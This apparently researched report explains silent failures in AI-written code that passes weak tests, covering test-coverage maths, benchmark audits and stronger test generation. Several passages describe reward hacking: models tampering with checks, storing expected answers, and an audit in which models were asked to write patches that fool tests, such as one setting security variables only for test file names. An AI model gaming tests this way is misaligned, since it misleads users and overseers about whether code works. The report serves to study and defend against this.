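# Detecting silent failures in AI-generated code that passes its tests

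## What a silent failure is

AI coding models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. People usually test such a program by running it on a few examples whose answers they already know. A program can get all of those examples right and still give wrong answers on other inputs. If none of the checks in use catches the error, the program is a silent failure. Whoever accepted it has no reason to doubt it until someone runs it on an input the examples didn't cover.

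### Programs, tests and oracles

A specification describes the output a program should give for each input. For most programming exercises, it is a few sentences of prose. A test runs the program on one input and checks whether the output is right. The part of the test that checks the output is called the oracle, and it is usually the hardest part to supply.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use a program that reports whether a year is a leap year to explain the difficulty. Years that divide by 4 are leap years, except those that divide by 100, unless they also divide by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. If a tester runs the program on 1900 and gets "no", they can't tell whether the program is right without some independent way of knowing the correct answer. Anyone can look up leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in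 advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the "oracle problem".

In programming exercises, the usual oracle is a reference solution, a program that someone already trusts. The tester runs the reference solution and the program under inspection on the same input and compares the outputs. The input also has to be legal. If the task rules out negative numbers, mishandling them is not a bug. A test with a legal input and the correct expected output is a sound test, and every correct program passes it. A revealing test is a sound test that the program under inspection fails.

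The base tests are the small collection, or test suite, that comes with a task and is used to decide whether a program is accepted. Held-out tests play no part in that decision; researchers run them afterwards to check whether the accepted program is correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 base tests per task in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. An extended version, MBPP+, adds 105.4 tests per task, which serve well as held-out tests. However, they still cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and Zhang found that some are unsound, meaning that they reject correct code.

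### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "false positive"

A program is either correct or wrong, and a check either accepts it or reports a fault. That gives four outcomes.

| | Check accepts the program | Check reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | Rightly accepted | False alarm |
| **Program is wrong** | False pass | Caught |

The check may be a test suite or an auditor, which is a second AI model that inspects the program and either reports a fault or reports nothing. The model that wrote the program is called the solver. Some set-ups also allow abstention, where the solver declines to give a program. A false pass becomes a silent failure when no other check, such as an auditor, catches the fault that the tests missed.

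Research papers use "false positive" for two opposite errors, which causes confusion. Zhang, who studies test suites, treats a pass as the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study auditors and treat a report of a fault as the positive result, so a false positive is a correct program that the auditor flags. A method that reduces one error can easily increase the other. Calling the first a "false pass" and the second a "false alarm" distinguishes them.

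### A street with two lanterns

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a false pass to motivate FixAudit, a method for training one model to find and repair such bugs. In the task, lanterns stand along a straight street, and each lights the same distance *d* in both directions. The program must find the smallest *d* that lights the whole street.

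The distance *d* must be large enough for the first lantern to reach the start of the street, for the last to reach the end, and for each lantern to cover half the gap to each neighbour. The right answer is the largest of these distances.

The flawed program sorts the lanterns, measures the distance from the last lantern to the end of the street, and goes through the gaps between neighbours. It never looks at the distance from the start of the street to the first lantern. Now take a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9:

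- The last lantern is 10 − 9 = 1 from the end.
- Half the gap between the lanterns is (9 − 8) / 2 = 0.5.
- The first lantern is 8 from the start, which the program ignores.

The program outputs 1.0, but the correct answer is 8.0. With a radius of 1, the two lanterns would light the street from 7 to 10 and leave the other seven tenths dark.

Yet this program passed every public test that came with the task. The missing step makes no difference when another part of the street needs a larger radius than the left end. With lanterns at 1 and 5, for instance, the right end needs a radius of 5, and the program correctly answers 5. The code looks sensible, runs without errors and gets most of the logic right.

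### Why a few tests miss rare bugs

Suppose a bug produces a wrong output on a share *q* of all inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random. One test misses the bug with probability 1 − *q*. If the tests are independent, the chances multiply, and all *n* of them miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a bug that shows up in one run out of ten. Five runs all succeed 59% of the time, and it takes 44 runs for a better than 99% chance of at least one failure. Rarer bugs take many more runs to detect. A leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400, so its failure rate *q* is 0.75%.

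The table gives the chance that every test misses the bug. Three and 105 tests are roughly the sizes of the MBPP and MBPP+ suites. Eight is close to the average for HumanEval, another common benchmark, which has 7.7 tests per problem according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Share of inputs that trigger the bug | 3 tests | 8 tests | 105 tests | 1,000 tests |
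|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 43% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Three tests will almost always miss a bug that affects one input in a hundred, and 105 tests will still miss it about a third of the time.

The formula needs some care because *q* depends on how the tester draws the inputs as well as on the program. For example, if two lanterns are placed at random on the street, the left end decides the answer in 5 cases out of 12, so the flawed program is wrong about 42% of the time, and three random tests would all miss the bug only one time in five. With a thousand lanterns, the left end seldom decides the answer, so the program is wrong just under 3% of the time, and three random tests would all miss the bug 92% of the time. People who write tests by hand pick typical cases instead of drawing at random, and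 if typical cases never trigger a bug, its *q* is zero for those tests.

Independence is the other weak point. Tests from one author or one generator tend to try similar things, so if the first misses a bug, the second probably will too. Ma and colleagues describe this with an effective number of tests:

*n*_eff ≈ *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between tests, meaning how much they tend to catch the same errors. Suppose ρ is a modest 0.05 and each test has a 1% chance of detecting a bug. By this approximation, 105 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and they miss the bug 84% of the time instead of the 35% expected if all 105 were independent. Adding more tests of the same sort barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20 in this case. When Ma and colleagues generated random tests for a large set of contest problems, the share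 of wrong programs the tests caught did level off below 100%. A single test that targets the right case, such as the street with both lanterns at the far end, can be more useful than hundreds of ordinary ones.

### Crashes, tampering and security flaws

A crash during a test is easy to notice, but a crash on an input that nobody tested can be a silent failure. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) re-examined programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming-contest site, that had passed its official tests. Of the 589 programs that turned out to be wrong, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed, and all were silent failures under the official tests.

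*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes a different kind of quiet failure, in which a program runs into an error, suppresses it and carries on in a degraded state. The fault lies in how the program handles problems such as a lost connection or a missing file. The lantern program runs without any such problem but computes the wrong number. The two kinds overlap when a suppressed error leads to a wrong output on a legal input.

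Tampering differs in how the program passes its tests. A model might rewrite the code that does the checking, store the expected answers to known tests, or make the program exit before the tests can fail. Zhang separates these engineered exploits, which leave a visible trace in the code, from "natural" false passes. A natural false pass reads like an honest attempt at the task but is wrong, so looking for signs of cheating will not find it.

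The term "silent failure" causes confusion mainly because it is also used for security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) applies it to code that passes its functional tests but contains a vulnerability. In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs, for which the outputs were right. Functional tests check whether a program does what it should for ordinary users, and may not check what a hostile user could make it do. This report covers the narrower case in which the program gives a wrong result on a legal input.

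### Silent to which check?

Whether a program's failure is silent depends on which checks are run. The failures in the AtCoder programs were silent until Xie and colleagues had AI coding agents write new tests for the old problems. The studies also disagree about which check should decide whether a program is correct, which matters a great deal when comparing their numbers.

| Study | What lets the error through | What stands for the truth |
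|---|---|---|
| Zhang | The base tests of MBPP | The extra tests of MBPP+ |
| Xie and colleagues | AtCoder's official tests | Agreement among independently written accepted solutions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | An AI auditor | The base tests |
| Bai and colleagues | Functional checks | Security analysis and human review |

In Zhang's experiments, the base tests can miss bugs, but Agarwal and colleagues use them as the standard for correctness. Their solver writes a program, their auditor reads it and may write one test meant to expose a bug, and the program is then judged by the base tests. A silent failure in their sense is a program that fails the base tests without the auditor having caught a bug.

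These definitions classify the lantern program differently. It passes its base tests, so Zhang would call it a false pass once a held-out test exposed it, but Agarwal and colleagues would score it as correct. If an auditor came up with the street of length 10 and lanterns at 8 and 9, it would have found a real bug, but they would score the finding as a false alarm. A "silent failure rate" therefore measures gaps in a test suite in studies like Zhang's, and an auditor's lapses in studies like Agarwal's.

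### When test results become rewards

Test suites are also used to train the models that write code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn high rewards more likely. For programming tasks, the reward can come directly from the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model this way, running its answers to coding-competition problems against predefined test cases.

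Most of the experiments discussed below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's score, its "advantage", is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

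advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move the model. Say a model writes eight programs for one task, and each program earns 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If two pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two that passed get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six that failed get about −0.58 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

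Suppose one of the two passing programs is correct and the other is a false pass. Both get +1.73, so training pushes the model equally towards each. Because the tests do not change, the wrong program will earn the same reward every time the model writes it.

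## How often accepted code is wrong

A test suite that accepts one in five wrong programs does more harm the more often the model writes wrong programs. A measured error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the programs.

### What a pass implies

Let *p* be the share of a solver's programs that are correct, and let *f* be the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong programs that the tests accept. If every correct program passes, the correct share among accepted programs is

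*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *f* = 0.2 and a solver gets 60 programs in 100 right, 8 of the 40 wrong ones pass, so 60 of the 68 accepted programs are correct, or 88%. On harder tasks, the same solver might get only 5 in 100 right. If the tests are just as good at catching wrong programs, so that *f* is still 0.2, 19 of the 95 wrong programs pass, and only 5 of the 24 accepted programs are correct, or 21%.

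The false-pass rate is 20% on both the easier and the harder tasks, but 12% of accepted programs are wrong on the easier tasks and 79% on the harder ones. Benchmark audits often report a third figure, the share of tasks for which someone has written a wrong program that passes the tests.

### Sampling until something passes

Developers often let a model write programs until one passes the tests. This makes a pass more likely, but it doesn't make the passing program more likely to be correct. Each attempt starts afresh, with a chance *p* of producing a correct program that passes and a chance (1 − *p*)*f* of producing a wrong one that passes. Because these chances don't change between attempts, a program that passes on a later attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

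Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that an attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most *N* attempts is

(*p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

More attempts raise the second factor towards 1 and leave the first alone. For the harder tasks above, with *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

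| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes | Correct share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 5% | 19% | 21% |
| 5 | 25% | 16% | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 6% | 19% | 74% | 21% |
| No limit | 0% | 21% | 79% | 21% |

The last column stays constant only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose half the tasks have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0.05. After one attempt each, 71% of the accepted programs are correct. If the solver keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, the figure falls to 55%. The easy tasks pass early, so most of the extra attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is less likely to be correct.

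In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used the larger EvalPlus suites to decide which were correct. For some of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the stronger GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling, however many attempts it gets.

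They also weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when it is correct more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when computing time was not counted. At a high enough ratio, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

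This evidence is limited because the tasks are short exercises and most of the gap between weak and strong models came from a subset with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten false passes by hand. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into integers. The base tests missed this because they contained only integers. The researchers note that many of these exercises don't specify how to treat unusual inputs such as an empty list, so some programs counted as wrong may only have made a different reasonable choice.

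Iyengar reanalysed their released programs and added a set of contest problems. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false-pass rate *f* rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, so a rate measured on one model can't be applied to another. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the denominators differ. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, presumably because they are nearly right, but it writes far fewer of them. If the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, these values of *f* mean that 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

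The later work also makes the result less pessimistic. Iyengar proves that after *N* attempts, false passes lower the success rate by at most *N* × *f* compared with a check that never accepts a wrong program. When false passes are rare, the first several attempts are therefore nearly as useful as they would be with a perfect check. On the contest problems, whose public tests seldom accept wrong programs, a 64-fold larger budget raised the share of tasks solved from about 3% to 15%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the outcome depends on what the model can generate as well as on the verifier's errors. The ceiling remains unless the check improves or there is a better way to choose among accepted programs than a plain pass.

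### Patches written to fool the tests

Much of the evidence on larger programs comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives a bug report (called an issue) and the project's code, and writes a patch. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the tests from the project's own fix, known as the gold patch.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how many code RL training tasks would accept a wrong patch. The first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6% of 49 tasks. By November, further checks had changed that number and several others.

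For each task in the audit, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Of the 127 patches the model proposed, 25 passed, and these covered 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6%.

But some of those patches were correct. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch matched the gold patch, apart from one trivial difference in how a function returned. For the other 11 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those from the gold patch. Of 20 patches, 18 behaved differently, including at least one on each task. One of these, for the web framework Django, set the required security variables only for the file names that appear in the test. The corrected rate is 11 of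 49, or 22.4%.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with part of the gold patch visible and three times without it. The Sonnet 5.5 figures below are averages.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
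| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the gold patch on an input the issue doesn't mention and still be a legitimate fix. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. The sample is narrow, since the tasks come from only two of the 12 projects. The attacker was trying to fool the tests, so none of these rates can be used as *f* for a model that is trying to solve the issue.

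The same attack on R2E-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training, had a less certain result. Of 20 sampled tasks, 16 were usable, and on 4 of those an attacker's patch passed the tests. On two of the four, every passing patch came with a description that matched the real fix, so those patches may have been correct. Rajan kept only excerpts of the patches, which isn't enough to check, so the number of tasks that accepted a wrong patch is between 2 and 4.

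Models appear to score modestly higher on tasks with weak tests. The June version compared 134 public submissions to SWE-bench and reported pass rates 14.1 points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on others of similar difficulty. That result has not held up well, because randomly chosen sets of tasks produce a gap that large 8% of the time and removing the three mistaken tasks cuts it to 7.6 points. The gap is 28.6 points for the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run, and random sets almost never match it. But most of that gap reflects whether a task can be passed at all, since flagging every task on which Sonnet 5.5 got any patch through, right or wrong, gives 27.1 points. After pooling three runs and comparing only with other passable tasks, Rajan still finds an effect (p = 0.014) but describes it as modest.

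The results for the repairs changed even more. A model wrote extra tests to block the wrong patches, and another model judged whether they worked. Of the extra tests that ran to a clear result, 61.9% failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected correct code. The June version had reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan ran the tests from one set of repairs against the wrong patches, only 1 of the 7 tasks that the judge had passed as repaired was actually repaired. The reruns also revealed a silent failure in the audit's own code. When only part of a patch fitted, a script applied that part, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

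### Wrong fixes that nobody asked for

The newer versions of the audit also examine patches from models asked to solve the issue, which is closer to ordinary use. One set consists of 5,016 recorded attempts that researchers used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests.

Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the gold patches. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged whether each difference in that smaller group mattered, and called 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. A second AI reviewer judged more of them wrong. The two agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of them. One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The rate among all accepted patches would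 be slightly lower, because the 873 exclude the roughly 7% of accepted patches that are identical to the gold patch.

Two other training sets gave lower rates, 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled any of these cases. Probes with only a few inputs can miss faults, so the true rates may be higher.

The share of accepted patches found to be wrong depends on the standard of proof, most clearly on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two AI reviewers both called 47 of them wrong (3.5%), and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9%), which is best read as a minimum. TestJack, a separate audit that Rajan cites, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark.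 It used other models and attempts, but much of the disagreement probably comes from what each audit requires before it calls a patch wrong.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject correct programs, a possibility the discussion so far has ignored. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required a particular implementation or checked features that the issue never mentioned. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

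This is the reverse of a false pass, but it also affects how likely a passing program is to be correct. If only half of the correct programs pass, *p*/2 replaces *p* in the formula wherever *p* stands for accepted programs. With *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, the share of accepted programs that are correct then drops from 88% to 79%. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a good model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have tests that reject correct code.

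OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some gold patches from memory. These memorised fixes are correct, but they make *p* higher on the benchmark than on new work, so a pass on an unfamiliar task deserves less confidence than a pass on the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged that the main problem in 4.1% of tasks was tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, while human engineers put the share at 9.4%. Rajan found a higher rate by attacking the tests. In a sample of 100 tasks from a repaired version of the benchmark, 23 accepted a wrong patch.

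Stronger tests don't settle every case either. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 60 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified but failed a tougher suite, SWE-ABS, and 30 patches originally labeled correct. AI agents and the researchers checked the labels and found that 8 of the 60 were in fact correct. Most of those 8 had failed because SWE-ABS required a detail that the issue didn't specify. They also found that 3 of the 30 were wrong on inputs that neither suite tested.

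Another possible standard is the judgement of a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

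Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so the rejections don't show that half the patches were wrong. The agents, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally get. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The result is good evidence that passing the tests doesn't make a patch acceptable, but weaker evidence about how often the code produces wrong results.

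### Working code that isn't secure

The gap is wider when "wrong" includes security flaws. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports on a test that gave 200 tasks to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to expose.

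Checkmarx, which sells application-security products, paid for the study. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, an independent research organisation, carried it out and controlled the design and conclusions. The announcement of the original report, Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, instead gives the main result as the share of *working* code that is secure, 24% to 36%. Under Lagonsin's wording, that share could be anywhere from 25% to 43%. Either way, more than half of the working code contained the flaw. Both benchmarks in the study test for specific known weaknesses, so the figure doesn't apply to code in general.

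Lagonsin reports that telling the models to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in full projects. Having them list possible threats before writing the code and review it afterwards raised the share of working and secure answers to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computation.

Earlier agents had shown a similar gap on SusVibes, one of the two benchmarks. In Zhao (2025), the best agent solved 57% of tasks correctly but only 11.8% securely, so 79.3% of its correct solutions were insecure.

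Bai and colleagues studied what goes wrong in code that passes its tests by running seven agent systems, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks. When a patch passed the functional checks but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it, a researcher reviewed it by hand. This review confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, or 16.5%. In 48.2% of these failures the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 30.6% it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21.2% it had added an inadequate protection.

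The 16.5% is probably an underestimate, because flaws that neither the scanner nor the score flagged never reached the reviewer. It also comes from one small, older model. Bai and colleagues report that AI reviewers inside the agent systems failed to stop the confirmed cases. Those cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and fixed, so the study can't show how often such reviewers succeed.

Fixing a vulnerability can also break the program for ordinary users. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests newer agents on security repairs, checks whether a patched program still behaves properly on harmless inputs. Without this check but with all the others, the agents' average success rate was 8.1 points higher. A manual review of 18 patches that failed only this check, all written by the agent Codex, found that every one was a bad repair.

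## Generating stronger tests when the right answer is not known

Most of the audits described so far found wrong programs by comparing them with a reference solution or a gold patch. Someone who asks a model for new code usually has neither. They can still generate more test inputs, but they need another way to tell which outputs are right.

### The two halves of a test

To reveal a bug, a test needs an input that triggers it and the correct output for that input. A bug like the one in the lantern program stays hidden if the input is badly chosen, and a wrong expected output makes the test unsound.

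Finding an input that exposes a bug takes some skill. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reports that models of that time struggled to expose the harder bugs and fell well short of human experts. But a tester can compensate by trying many inputs, since a computer can generate thousands with little effort. The expected outputs are often harder to get because of the oracle problem. A model that misunderstood the task when it wrote the program may misunderstand it again when it writes the test.

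He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, examined AceCoder, a method that asks a model for 20 tests, each with an input and its expected output, and then drops any that another model's solution fails. In one task, a program had to find the most expensive meal on a menu with up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes. The tests left after filtering had at most five of each. He, Choi and colleagues explain that the model keeps to cases simple enough to answer confidently, while longer tests are more likely to contain mistakes and get filtered out.

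### EvalPlus: small changes to known inputs

One solution is to generate only the inputs and let a trusted program supply the outputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did this for HumanEval, whose 164 tasks each come with a reference solution. Their tool, EvalPlus, works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, then writes about 30 new inputs per task. These are the seeds.
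2. A program picks a seed and makes a small change that suits its data type. For example, it adds 1 to a number, removes an item from a list or repeats part of a string.
3. If the new input breaks the task's rules, the program discards it. Otherwise the input joins the pool, where the program can change it again.
4. The reference solution and the program under inspection both run on every input. Any difference in their outputs counts as a failure.

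Comparing two programs in this way is called differential testing. HumanEval+, the resulting suite, has an average of 764 tests per task.

In one task, a program had to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the items but then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The base tests missed the bug because their numbers happened to come out in order. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, the program returned the numbers in the wrong order.

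GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The larger drops in the paper's summary, up to 28.9%, are relative changes rather than percentage points. The biggest single-attempt drop, 23.1%, was a fall from 15.9% to 12.2%. The new tests also changed the ranking of models. WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT on the original tests but scored slightly higher on the new ones.

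Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected a small set that still caught the wrong programs other models had written and the bugs the researchers had planted in the reference solutions. With 16 tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full suite.

They also checked the oracle itself by rewriting all 164 reference solutions and comparing the new versions with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 12-31-1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the base tests had revealed this.

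Researchers still use EvalPlus suites as held-out tests, as Stroebl and Zhang did in the studies above, but newer methods generate better test inputs. In a 2026 comparison by Xie and colleagues, a generator modelled on EvalPlus caught 71% of a set of wrong contest programs, while an AI agent's tests caught 95%. The EvalPlus-style generator was at a disadvantage because contest inputs are plain text, so it had to guess the data types.

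### HardTests: models that write input generators

Contest problems often allow inputs with 100,000 numbers or more. A model can't reliably type out an input of that size, but it can write a short program that generates one. He and colleagues used this idea to build HardTests, a set of tests for 26,600 problems. They had GPT-4o produce inputs in four ways:

- **Direct:** The model writes ten small inputs, similar to the examples in the problem.
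- **Random:** The model writes a program that generates random legal inputs.
- **By category:** If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a generator for each category instead. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass.
- **Adversarial:** The model describes some flawed solutions, works out where they would fail and writes a generator for each of those situations.

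An example in their prompt shows why adversarial inputs matter. The task is to decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A careless program answers "yes" to every even number, which is wrong only for 2. A random input will be 2 one time in a hundred, while an adversarial generator can produce it every time.

To get the expected outputs, He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written solutions to each problem. They required two of these to agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and kept the outputs on which the two agreed. The process succeeded for 82% of the problems they tried, at an average cost of $0.23 each. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. An earlier abstract, *HardTests*, gives the dataset's size as 47,000 problems, roughly the number the researchers had collected before filtering.

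The HardTests paper measured its tests by precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, the quantity calculated in the previous section. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The table compares HardTests with TACO, an older dataset in which a model wrote the test inputs directly. The programs came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

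| Difficulty | TACO precision | TACO recall | HardTests precision | HardTests recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 65.5% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 90.0% | 55.9% | 95.0% |

On the hardest problems, HardTests tripled precision, but 44% of the programs it accepted were still wrong. The result again depended heavily on which model wrote the programs, and precision on the same problems was 82% for programs by GPT-4o. The adversarial inputs helped most at difficulty 2, where they raised precision from 53% to 95%.

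These figures overstate the gain for silent failures as defined here, because He and colleagues also count a program as wrong if it is too slow. About 30% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, and large adversarial inputs are especially good at catching slow programs. For programs written by people, only 15% of the wrong ones were too slow, and HardTests had no advantage in precision, averaging 79.1% against TACO's 81.5%. However, HardTests accepted far more of the correct programs (93.0% against 80.8%).

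He and colleagues also used the tests to provide training rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They then tested both versions on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
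| Trained with TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The differences in the middle column are only one or two problems. The improvement over ten attempts is larger, about nine problems, but it comes from one training run per set of tests.

### Agents that audit an official test suite

Xie and colleagues audited AtCoder's official tests using ordinary coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which had no special training in writing tests.

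The audit was "target-blind". For each of 106 problems, the agent saw the problem statement and one correct human solution, but not the official tests, AtCoder's verdicts or any of the programs the researchers would later check. It could use any strategy to write up to 50 inputs. In all 106 Codex runs, the agent wrote some wrong solutions of its own to use as probes. Because the inputs don't target a particular program, the researchers could run the same suite on every submission, whereas an agent that attacks one program at a time has to start again for each.

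The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. To decide whether a program was wrong, they needed an expected output and proof that the input was valid.

To get the expected output for each input, the researchers ran eight accepted human solutions and took the majority answer, a method called a consensus oracle. The agent had seen one of the eight, but that solution couldn't form a majority alone. If a larger group of accepted programs gave the same output as the flagged program, or the expected output was in doubt for another reason, the researchers could find the right answer with a brute-force solution. Such a program tries every possibility, so it is slow but easy to get right.

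A program called an input validator checked whether each input obeyed the rules in the problem statement. A model wrote each validator from the statement alone. Before using a validator, the researchers confirmed that it accepted every official input and rejected an empty one.

Codex's tests produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 because a larger group of accepted programs disagreed with the eight references, and another 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. That left the 589 wrong programs mentioned earlier, or 2.9% of those checked. Tiny inputs exposed some of them. One program that was supposed to find repeated stretches of text returned 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa".

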